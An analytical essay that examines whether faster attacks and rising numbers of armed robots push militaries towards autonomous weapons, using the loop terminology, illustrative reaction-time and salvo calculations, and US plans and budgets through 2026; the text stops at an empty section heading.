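# Why faster attacks and growing numbers of armed robots push armed forces towards autonomous weapons

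## Engagement, autonomy and the human's place in the decision to fire

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The US Navy has had one since 1980, a gun that protects ships against incoming missiles, and armed forces are now developing drones, boats and aircraft that could work the same way. People who argue for such weapons usually say that attacks arrive too fast for people to respond to, and that there are more armed drones and robots than people to control them. How far either reason holds depends on what a person still does when a weapon fires, and the usual terms for that are muddled.

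### A ship with nine to twenty seconds

From October 2023, the US destroyer *Carney* spent about half a year shooting down missiles and drones, most of them fired at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea by the Houthis, Iran-backed rebels in Yemen. The fastest were anti-ship ballistic missiles. The ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters in May 2024 that countering one took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*).

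A good deal has to happen in that time. The crew has to detect the missile and work out where it is going ("Is it inbound?" is one of the questions that Task & Purpose gives), choose a weapon that can still reach it, fire, and see whether the shot worked. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain: the steps from finding a target through identifying, deciding and striking to checking the result. An engagement is a narrower thing, the act of applying force to one particular target, from the decision to fire to the hit or miss. (Navies count more loosely. The US Navy credits *Carney* with 51 engagements in six months, but Stancy also writes of a single December engagement in which the ship shot down 14 drones. Counted by target, that makes fourteen.)

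Robertson credited his watch team, the ship's systems and what he called "pre-planned responses", which are drills that set in advance how the crew will respond to a given kind of threat. So people did decide what to do, but they probably made much of that decision before the missile was launched.

*A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon) reports that in January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely*, seconds from impact, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Phalanx is a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. US destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report that The War Zone quotes in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A senior defence official would not tell Military Times (2024) why the crew had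 resorted to the gun.

In June 2025, two attack drones closed on the destroyer *Thomas Hudner*. A missile hit one of them less than a mile out, and by then the other was too near for missiles. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), the ship's "combat management system decided to engage" it with the deck gun, and the third shot hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship. "Decided" could equally mean that the computer opened fire or that it chose the gun and left a sailor to pull the trigger.

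### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify these possibilities by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, as on *Thomas Hudner*, where the computer aims the gun and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine engages by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

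The US Department of Defense uses similar categories with different names. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "semi-autonomous" weapons have a human in the loop, "human-supervised" autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have the human out of the loop.

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has called for legally binding limits on autonomous weapons, defines them in nearly the same way, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human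 intervention after activation. Outlook India explained in October 2026 that these weapons do this by comparing what their sensors pick up (heat, shape, movement, speed) with a target profile that someone has set in advance.

Both definitions are functional, meaning that they classify a weapon by what it does, however sophisticated it is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and note that it covers missiles that home on radar emissions, missile-interception systems and even landmines. They think it is too broad for most purposes. But a stricter definition can be too narrow. The British defence ministry used to reserve autonomy for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The broad definition is more useful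 for judging the arguments from speed and numbers because it puts a forty-year-old ship's gun and a new drone with image recognition in the same class, so the gun's long record counts as evidence about the drone.

### Three things that are not autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone has a person at the controls who picks the target and gives the order to strike. The drone is still remotely piloted even if software holds it steady, navigates or draws a box around a vehicle on the screen.

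Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone in its last seconds of flight to a target a person has already chosen. The Department of Defense classes it as semi-autonomous as long as the operator still decides which target to attack. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that the operator of an interceptor drone (a drone built to destroy other drones in the air) selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command, and the interceptor does the rest.

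A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The Israeli military describes its data-processing tools this way, saying that analysts identify targets and officers authorise them.

The boundaries are reasonably clear except where they depend on the meaning of "select". Under the American rules, an operator need not pick out each tank. Choosing a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, is enough, but choosing "any tank of this model" is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether a person has selected those targets if the drones then search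 for them one by one, and a twenty-minute delay is not unusual in war.

### What the loop labels hide

No treaty or agreed body of law uses "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as categories. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not contain the words "human in the loop". In 2021, however, the colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office said that policy required him to have a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he "is simply wrong".

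Writers also disagree about which weapons belong in which category. The Congressional Research Service equates "semi-autonomous" with in the loop, whereas an encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), equates it with on the loop. The Phalanx gun can fit all three categories. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats for a person to track. A sailor who then watches, ready to switch it off, is on the loop. *Warfare* nevertheless groups the gun with out-of-the-loop weapons, on the grounds that a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The entry treats the difference between on and out of the loop as a matter of degree, which seems right, because an off switch becomes less useful as the time available to use it shrinks.

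The same hardware can also be given different labels. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in "the choice to let it" act alone. So an outsider who takes apart a captured drone may learn what it could do without learning how its owners operated it.

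The most serious problem with labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" is that they do not measure how much a person decides. A sailor who has nine seconds to approve a shot that a computer recommends is in the loop, but may be doing little more than not objecting. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target and cannot be recalled after launch. The human is out of the loop, even though a commander authorised the attack and an operator chose when and where to launch. Horowitz would therefore replace the loop terms with "human judgment" over the use of force.

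He is right that the labels suggest continuous supervision that many ordinary missiles never had. But "judgment" is an even looser term, and a person who activates a weapon on a general target profile may not know which object it will hit, or when. With the labels, someone can at least check whether a person approved an engagement before it happened. That check is more useful if one also knows how long the person had to decide and how often people in that role refuse.

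### Two claims and three speeds

The argument about speed is that a ship's defenders have limited time between detecting an attack and being hit, and a person needs some minimum time to understand the situation and approve a response. If the person needs more time than the attack allows, requiring human approval for each engagement means losing the ship, so the machine has to engage by itself. Attacking with more weapons at once leaves less time for each decision. If four missiles arrive within the same twenty seconds, an officer who approves shots one after another has five seconds for each. The argument about speed therefore also covers saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle.

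The *Carney* example complicates the claim. Its captain gave times of nine to twenty seconds but still described a watch team that responded. The claim depends on whether human approval must come within those seconds or can come earlier, as a pre-planned response or an order to switch the gun to automatic, and whether earlier approval still counts as approval of the specific engagement.

The argument from numbers is that armed forces are acquiring armed drones and robots faster than they can train people to operate them one by one. Each person must therefore supervise several, and beyond some number the machines must either wait for attention or act unsupervised. Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". The argument depends on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. It also depends on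 which tasks the software takes over. If the software does the flying and searching, one person might still approve every shot for a dozen drones, as long as the drones do not all find targets in the same minute.

"Speed" itself covers three different things, and advocates slide between them.

- The speed of a single engagement runs in seconds. Only here can a person be physically too slow to approve a shot.
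- The speed of planning is the time it takes to find targets, choose among them and assign weapons, which software can cut from days to hours or minutes. A staff that plans faster may hit more targets, but in most cases nothing stops it from taking another ten minutes over one of them.
- The speed of adapting equipment runs in weeks or months. In Taylor (2026), *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, a US admiral describes how the navy has shortened the time between noticing a gap in a ship's defences and sending a fix to the ship at sea.

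The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He was complaining about how slowly the Pentagon buys and adapts equipment. The complaint may well be justified, but it is not a reason to take a person out of any decision to fire.

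### The rival explanations

Besides faster attacks and growing numbers of armed robots, armed forces have two other reasons to want autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut a remotely piloted drone's radio link, leaving it useless unless it can carry on alone. Armed forces also want to save soldiers' lives by sending machines in their place. All four motives can lead to the same purchase, so the purchase alone is little evidence of which motive was behind it. But each motive would lead us to expect something different about where machines will take over the choice of target, and what would make armed forces return that choice to humans.

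| Explanation | Where autonomy should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of attack | Defences against weapons that are seconds away, even with the crew beside the gun | Autonomy aimed mostly at parked or slow targets |
| Numbers | Units with more working machines than operators | Demand for autonomy stays as strong after the force trains more operators |
| Jammed links | Weapons that depend on radio, above all near the target | Drones on a cable, which no jammer can reach, get the same autonomy |
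| Saving lives | Dangerous jobs, with remote control or without | Operators already sit out of reach, and the force still wants autonomy |

Ships' guns come close to isolating speed as the reason for automation, because the other common reasons mostly don't apply. The operator of a Phalanx is on board, so there is no distant radio link to jam. The automatic mode takes nobody out of danger, since the whole crew stays on the ship. A shortage of operators is also an unlikely reason on a destroyer with a full watch.

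The wish to save soldiers' lives explains why an army wants robots. But remote control already takes the pilot out of an attack drone's cockpit, so this motive explains autonomy only where the drone's operators are within reach of enemy fire. It can also strengthen the argument that growing numbers of robots push armies towards autonomy, because each robot that replaces a soldier is another machine that somebody has to control.

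Jamming is the stronger alternative to speed as an explanation for the move towards autonomous weapons. Both the Congressional Research Service and Horowitz give lost or unreliable communications as a main reason for new autonomous weapons, while the US Department of Defense's directive mentions "time-critical or saturation attacks" only in connection with defence. This suggests that speed accounts for the guns that protect ships and bases, and jamming for much of the rest. But a lost link does not force armed forces to rely on autonomy in the way that an incoming missile does. An earlier edition of the directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft from picking a new target by itself if it lost communications. It could finish the attack its operator had chosen or abandon it.

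## Calculations of reaction time and mass attack

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close to its target. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance called the radar horizon. In kilometres this is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, the horizon is about 27.6 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds.

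A taller mast helps only a little. For the same problem with the radar at 30 metres, RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, calculates a radar horizon of 31.8 km. The extra ten metres give the crew about 14 more seconds against the slower missile and 5 against the faster one.

### A time budget for one missile

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding whether to fire. Suppose they need 10 seconds to detect and track the missile, and another 5 to identify it as hostile. Suppose also that their interceptor averages 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 3 km out, because wreckage from a closer hit could still reach the ship. If the crew want the option of a second shot, they need 5 more seconds to see that the first has missed and fire again. These are round numbers for illustration, and a real ship's would differ.

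| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Latest moment to launch an interceptor | 79 s | 24 s |
| Time left for a person to approve one shot | 64 s | 9 s |
| The same, keeping time for a second shot | 53 s | None (8 s short) |

An officer has about a minute to approve fire against the slower missile, which is probably enough for a trained crew. The officer has nine seconds against the faster one, with no time for a second shot. To leave time for one, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor about seven seconds after the missile crossed the horizon, before they had finished tracking it. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for approval to a seventh, because detection and identification take as long as before.

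Physics limits the warning time for a given radar on a given ship, but a navy can gain time by putting a radar on an aircraft. At 3,000 metres, the radar's horizon for the same missile is about 235 km away, a distance the missile covers in 13 minutes at the slower speed and in more than four at the faster. The real gain would be smaller because the radar would still have to pick out a small missile from the reflections off the waves, and no navy can keep an aircraft above every ship all the time. Even so, a few minutes of warning would do more to make human approval feasible than any plausible improvement in how fast officers decide.

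Ballistic missiles come down from far above the horizon, so the horizon formula doesn't explain the nine to 20 seconds that the captain of the *Carney* described. The more likely limits are the missile's speed and the time the crew needs to work out where it will land.

### Approval as a queue

An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second and an altitude of 100 metres crosses the horizon of the 20-metre-high radar almost 60 km away and takes 20 minutes to arrive. That gives a person enough time to decide how to respond to one drone, but it is harder when there are many.

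If a person must approve each shot, decisions about the drones form a queue. Suppose that 24 drones come within range over 120 seconds and that each decision takes 15 seconds. One person can decide on 8 of them in that time. Deciding on all 24 takes 360 seconds of work, so three people would just keep pace, but only if they never paused and the drones came evenly, one every five seconds.

An attacker has good reason to send drones unevenly. Suppose 24 drones arrive in two groups of twelve, a minute apart, and the defenders must decide on each drone within 40 seconds of its arrival. Three people who each take 15 seconds per drone can decide on only six of the first group in time. They then have nothing useful to do until the second group arrives, when they again decide on six and miss six. The same three people could have decided on all 24 if the drones had arrived evenly over two minutes.

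The obvious remedy is more people. With four, the work fills only three quarters of their time. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to decide how many staff they need, gives an idea of the effect. If drones arrive at random and decision times vary around 15 seconds, about half of the drones still have to wait, but the average wait over a long attack is only about eight seconds. With three people, the queue would tend to grow for as long as the attack lasted. So the fourth person is worth a great deal, if there is one. A destroyer can perhaps find another officer, but a platoon with a few interceptor drones may not be able to. (The formula for fan-out rests on much the same sum.)

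Approving groups of targets helps far more than adding one person. If the 24 drones form four groups of six, one person has 30 seconds for each group and can keep up alone, but the time for each drone falls from 15 seconds to 5. If one radar track in fifty is something else, such as a friendly drone, a group of six has an 11 per cent chance of including at least one such track. Groups also take time to form. If a drone arrives every five seconds, the first waits 25 seconds for the sixth. That delay hardly matters for a slow drone but would use up most of the time available against a fast missile.

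Grouped approval also stops being approval of each engagement if it is taken too far. An officer who looks at six tracks on a screen and approves them all has still approved six engagements, if hastily. But approving everything that enters a certain sector in the next two minutes includes shots at drones that may not be on the screen yet, which puts the officer on the loop at best. This second kind of approval is attractive because it removes the queue entirely.

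### The salvo equation

A crew that falls behind in this way will stop fewer missiles. To estimate what that costs, naval analysts use an equation from Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treats a missile battle as an exchange of sudden pulses, unlike the steady gunfire of older battles. For each pulse,

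ships lost = (missiles arriving − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed per ship

In his symbols this is ΔA = (βB − a₃A) ÷ a₁. Fleet B has B ships, which each fire β well-aimed missiles. Fleet A has A ships, which each stop a₃ of those missiles, and a₁ hits put one of A's ships out of action. A "lost" ship is one that can no longer fight. Sinking it takes two to four times as much ordnance. If the defence can stop more missiles than arrive, fleet A loses no ships.

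Suppose a fleet has four ships, each of which can stop five missiles and is disabled by two hits. An attack with 20 missiles does no damage, 24 missiles disable two ships, and 28 disable all four. This threshold makes saturation attacks appealing, because sending 40 per cent more missiles than the fleet can stop disables all of it.

Slow approval also lowers the threshold, because it weakens the defence. Hughes includes a multiplier for "defender alertness", a number between 0 and 1 that reduces how many missiles each ship stops. He had unready or inattentive crews in mind, but a crew waiting for permission to fire has the same effect. If slow approval halves what the four ships can stop, 10 of the 20 missiles get through, and eight hits are enough to put all four ships out of action. With these numbers, the fleet loses one ship for every tenth of its defensive capacity that slow approval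 takes away.

In *Distributed Maritime Operations*, the retired US Navy captain Cowden applies the equation to a larger battle between two identical fleets of six ships. Each ship fires eight missiles, can stop six incoming ones and is put out of action by 2.64 hits. Each fleet therefore faces 48 missiles, stops 36, is hit by 12 and loses about 4.5 ships. Cowden calculates that if each ship could decoy one more missile, the damage would fall by half. By the same arithmetic, if each ship stopped one missile fewer, the fleet would lose all six ships.

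In Cowden's figures, each ship stops six missiles, including one by jamming and another with decoys. A crew can use both without deciding to destroy anything, so a navy worried about the time human approval takes could buy more jammers and decoys before it gives up that approval.

The equation assumes that no missile gets through until the defence reaches its limit, after which every missile hits. In practice, some missiles get through earlier. If interceptors stop only nine in ten of the missiles they are meant to stop, the four ships lose one ship to 20 missiles even when everyone approves promptly, and losses rise more gradually as the attack grows. If slow approval halves the defence, they still lose all four. Hughes describes a test by Thomas Beall, a naval officer, who ran the models against 14 battles of the two world wars. They gave a fair picture of each battle, but only when Beall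 entered what had actually happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit, which nobody knows beforehand. Cowden likewise calls the equations analytical tools and warns against using them to predict.

A more serious flaw in using the equation to argue for autonomy is that people can only make its results worse. Alertness and training enter as numbers that never exceed one, and Hughes writes that command and control can lower a fleet's performance but never raise it above the ideal. The equation can measure the harm from delay, but it leaves out airliners, so it can't measure the benefit when an officer holds fire because a radar track turns out to be one.

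### Boyd's loop and the attacker's clock

The usual argument for speed in attack comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. Military writers call this the OODA loop. According to the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), Boyd began with dogfights between jets, then spent two decades extending his ideas in lectures and briefings.

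Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces the chart on which Boyd explained why speed should win. A pilot or commander should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's loop. By the time the adversary has understood one move and begun to respond, the situation has changed again. The adversary becomes confused because their mental picture no longer matches events. This argument differs from the one about a missile 31 seconds away because the benefit comes from the enemy's confusion.

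Many people now apply the idea to AI. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, asks whether linking machines could make the loop nearly instantaneous and so be the key to "decision dominance".

Boyd's own evidence for the loop is weaker than its fame suggests. He claimed that American F-86 Sabres shot down about eleven MiG-15s in Korea for each Sabre lost, and he credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let pilots see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let them act sooner. From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* argues that the ratio was inflated. If so, Boyd had a much smaller advantage to explain. Quick reactions surely help in a dogfight, but Korea does not show that they give an eleven-to-one advantage.

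JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO air power centre, raises two further doubts. A commander may gain more by acting at the best moment than by acting soonest, and a model of two pilots may not fit a headquarters whose staff work at different speeds. Boyd's defenders can accept the first point. Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* says that he cared about tempo relative to the opponent, not speed for its own sake. This defence is fair, but it also means that his theory gives a reason to remove a 15-second approval from an attack only if those 15 seconds let the enemy catch up.

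A defender must respond before an incoming missile arrives, while an attacker can usually wait if the target is a bridge, an airfield or a parked column. But a missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so an attacker who waits may find it gone. And when two forces are hunting each other, the one that waits may be hit first.

If one of Cowden's two fleets strikes before the other has launched, the fleet it hits has about one and a half ships left. Those ships can fire fewer than 12 missiles, and the fleet that struck first can stop 36, so it loses nothing. This is the strongest case for speed in attack that can be made from the salvo equation.

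But "first" here means that the missiles must land before the other fleet launches its own. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 11 minutes to cover 200 km, and one at 900 takes nearly four. If both fleets find each other at the same time, each has several minutes to approve a launch and still get its missiles away. The advantage goes to a fleet that finds the other well before it is found, and Cowden says that firing effectively first depends on scouting. Software that searches faster would therefore help a good deal, and it would not need to fire any weapons.

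### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Boyd's loop treats time as the scarce resource. The economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, think human judgement will be scarcer. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and match these to Boyd's four steps. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a dot on the radar is a missile. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how bad it would be to lose the ship or to shoot down an airliner.

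Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this increases the demand for judgement about how to act on the predictions. An army that can identify a thousand possible targets a day has to decide whether to strike each one.

Let L be the harm from letting a missile through and W the harm from shooting at something harmless. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when the probability that the track is a missile exceeds W ÷ (W + L). A machine can estimate that probability, but somebody has to supply W and L. If shooting down an airliner would be nine times as bad as taking a hit, the crew should fire only when the probability is above 90 per cent. If the two are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

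Advocates of faster weapons can reply that people can make these judgements before the attack, not during the nine seconds, so judgement need not slow a weapon down. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a system that acts automatically once its prediction passes a confidence threshold. A person sets the conditions in advance and no longer decides each time whether to act. The article presents this as an alternative to Boyd, since the aim is to predict better than the enemy and not just to go through his loop faster.

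Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can specify their judgement precisely beforehand, one act of judgement can cover many cases, and automation can follow. In the underlying economics, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) find in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that how better prediction affects the importance of judgement in complex settings depends heavily on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible. Whether AI makes people more important in war therefore depends on how often commanders can write down what they want before they know what they will face.

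Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and they think these conditions are rare in war. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, they warn of weapons that fire on civilians or friendly troops. Defending a ship on an empty sea seems close to meeting both conditions, since few harmless things fly straight at a warship at 900 metres per second. A drone that searches a town for armoured vehicles is much further from meeting them. The argument from reaction time is also strongest in roughly the same cases as the ship's, so there is less disagreement over ships' defences than first appears.

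An enemy can also adapt to a defence that fires only at objects matching a certain profile, by making weapons that don't match it or by filling the sky with harmless things that do. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be at least as likely to be drawn out and inconclusive as fast. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they again predict uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy. These are forecasts, and a clever enemy might equally drive both sides to automate more. But setting the conditions beforehand does have a weakness, because somebody has to notice when they no longer fit and change them. A ship's crew can do that between raids, but an operator can't do it for a drone that has flown out of radio contact.

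## What armed forces say they want and what they buy

Plans, speeches and budgets are better evidence of why armed forces pay for autonomous weapons than calculations, which can only show when waiting for a person's approval would lose a ship. But officials write plans partly to win funding, and a force may announce a programme years before it has a working weapon.

### American plans since 2001

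The arguments from speed and numbers are at least 25 years old. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, Adams (2001) predicted that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. He wrote that until recently people had fought in "human space", the part of the world they can perceive with their own senses. Radar began to change that because crews could fire at an enemy they saw only as a green image on a screen. Adams cited the Phalanx gun as a weapon that could already search, track, fire and check the result by itself.

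He also wrote that in mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to its defence bill to speed up work on unmanned combat systems. The committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The armed forces met neither goal. Remote control would have satisfied both, so the goals are better evidence that the committee wanted to take people out of danger than that it wanted to let machines choose targets.

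The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) gives different reasons for different tasks. It lists "speed of reaction" among the human limits that make unmanned aircraft attractive, along with endurance and work in contaminated areas. It also predicts that aircraft able to perceive and act with little human input would shorten Boyd's loop, and calls this critical to countering increasingly automated enemy drones.

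Computerwoche quotes a passage from the same plan in which people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It also reports that by 2047 an aircraft's computers would assess a situation and act on it in micro- or nanoseconds. No fight in the air needs that speed, since a missile travelling at 900 metres per second moves less than a millimetre in a microsecond. The planners seem to have treated speed as good in itself, without asking how much any particular engagement needed.

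Armed forces were much more specific about staffing. In 2009 the Air Force was about 100 pilots short for its medium and large drones, and it wanted to expand to more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. It was also struggling to train enough analysts to study drone footage. One remedy was software that let one pilot control several aircraft. The Air Force expected this to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent. Automatic takeoff and landing would reduce the workload further.

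The shortage of pilots gave the Air Force a reason to automate flying but not the decision to fire, since the pilot can still approve every shot. It deferred automatic target engagement until 2025 to 2047, assuming that law and policy would allow it. By then it hoped to have swarms, in which one pilot would direct many aircraft at once.

The Air Force also worried about jamming. Besides autonomy, it planned protected satellite links, back-up data routes, and navigation that did not depend on GPS. It also wanted to keep crewed aircraft in case it lacked reliable links "or the political will to use autonomous strikes".

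Despite the date on its cover, the plan lasted less than five years before the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded it in February 2014. Even in 2009, the Air Force had promised to carry out the plan's immediate actions only if it could find the money. The plan is therefore good evidence of how officers reasoned, but much less so of what they would do.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published two studies of autonomy. In the first, from 2012, it valued autonomy mainly for extending what people can do, keeping them out of danger and reducing operators' workload. It added that people supervise every autonomous system at some level.

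In the second, in 2016, the board listed six conditions that make autonomy more valuable: decisions have to be fast, there is too much data for people to read, links are unreliable, many units have to coordinate, the mission is dangerous, or the work lasts a very long time. Its examples were cyber operations and missile defence for fast decisions, and undersea vehicles, which radio barely reaches even when nobody is jamming it, for unreliable links. This list is more useful than a general claim that war is getting faster, because anyone can check a proposed weapon against it. A drone that hunts parked lorries over a good radio link, for example, would not meet the condition about fast decisions.

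Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, turned similar ideas into a strategy he called the Third Offset. The first two offsets were nuclear weapons and then precision-guided ones, which the United States used to try to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. SSCI's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes the Third Offset as the latest name for a Soviet idea from the 1980s, to connect sensors and weapons so closely that the whole kill chain speeds up. Most of the time saved is in planning, when a staff finds targets and assigns weapons to them.

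In speeches in late 2015, however, Work gave a reason that does concern single engagements. His list of five technologies began with learning machines to defend against attacks too fast for people to handle, including cyberattacks, electronic attacks and missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound. If such a missile skimmed the waves, it would cover the 27.6 km from a ship's radar horizon in about 14 seconds, while the crew in the earlier example needed 15 seconds just to track and identify a missile. The next three technologies were ways for machines to help people, such as a pilot's helmet that combines data from the aircraft's sensors. The last was networked weapons that could keep working through jamming and cyberattack. Work therefore cited speed as a reason for autonomy in defence and jamming as a reason for autonomy in attack, much as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons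 does.

He also warned in 2016 that a rival might be more willing than the United States to delegate decisions to machines. This is a separate reason for autonomy, but a questionable one, because each side can cite the other's plans to justify its own.

### Replicator and the purchase of mass

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said that China's main advantage was mass, meaning more ships, more missiles and more people, and that the United States would respond with machines it could accept losing.

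The first weapon the Pentagon publicly named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a small missile that can circle while its operator looks for a target through its camera. The operator chooses what it hits, so the Pentagon bought weapons in large numbers while still having people select the targets. It also paid companies to write software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines, and one person would find it harder to control each machine in a group that large.

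By the deadline in August 2025, according to press reports, the programme had delivered hundreds of systems and not the promised thousands. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* puts the delays down to unreliable hardware and bottlenecks in the supply chain. (It also gives Replicator's goal as hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, which looks like a confusion with the programme that came next.)

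That programme, Drone Dominance, began in 2025 under the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on small one-way attack drones in four rounds. Between the first round and the last, the number of suppliers would fall from 12 to 5, the order would grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would drop from $5,000 to $2,300.

An order for 150,000 drones is weak evidence that an army will run short of pilots, because a drone that explodes on its target needs a pilot for only one flight. If each flight takes 20 minutes with preparation and a pilot flies for six hours a day, one pilot can use 18 drones a day, and about 280 pilots would use up the whole order in a month. Bad weather and jamming would slow them down, and an army spread over a long front would need many more pilots. Even then, a shortage would depend less on the size of the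 stock than on how many drones have to be in the air at the same moment. A swarm that attacks all at once would need many more operators than a unit that sends its drones one after another.

### From $225 million to $54.6 billion

Late in 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work, with a budget of $225 million. For 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for the group, more than 240 times as much and the largest sum so far. The Cipher Brief reports that this exceeds the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps, and that Replicator's troubles had convinced the Pentagon's leaders that AI software mattered more than hardware.

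The administration put the increase into a $350 billion request that it hoped to pass through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority. This made the money uncertain. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill matched the president's ordinary request and did not include the $350 billion. Reconciliation needs its own bill, so the omission was not a rejection. But members of both parties questioned the use of reconciliation for major technology programmes, and defence officials said they were ready to change their plans if the money did not come.

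In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends about $92 billion above the ordinary request for many priorities, including munitions, shipbuilding and drone and counter-drone technology. It argues that progress in these areas requires steady yearly increases, not "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's total for the bill is slightly below the president's, so it presumably offset most of these additions with cuts elsewhere. It does not say how much of the $92 billion is for drones, and the sum covers far too much else to stand in for the $54.6 billion.

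At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, whether its rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with the group's growth. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael said the rules "absolutely" needed updating, because of what adversaries could do and what the United States had learned in its war with Iran. He also gave two examples of the autonomy he wanted.

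One was machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Mines stay put, so nobody needs to decide within seconds, and the obvious reason to send machines is to keep sailors out of the minefield. The other was a space-based interceptor, part of the planned Golden Dome missile shield, that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it could release decoys and several warheads.

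The interceptor is as good an example of the need for speed as a ship's gun. If satellites needed 30 seconds to detect and track the launch, and the interceptor needed 45 to reach the missile, a person would have 15 seconds left to approve the shot. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would leave little more time. An error could also be far worse than one by a ship's gun, because the supposed missile might be a rocket carrying a satellite. But neither of Michael's examples explains why the Pentagon needs large numbers of armed drones that choose their own targets.

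### A command for autonomous warfare

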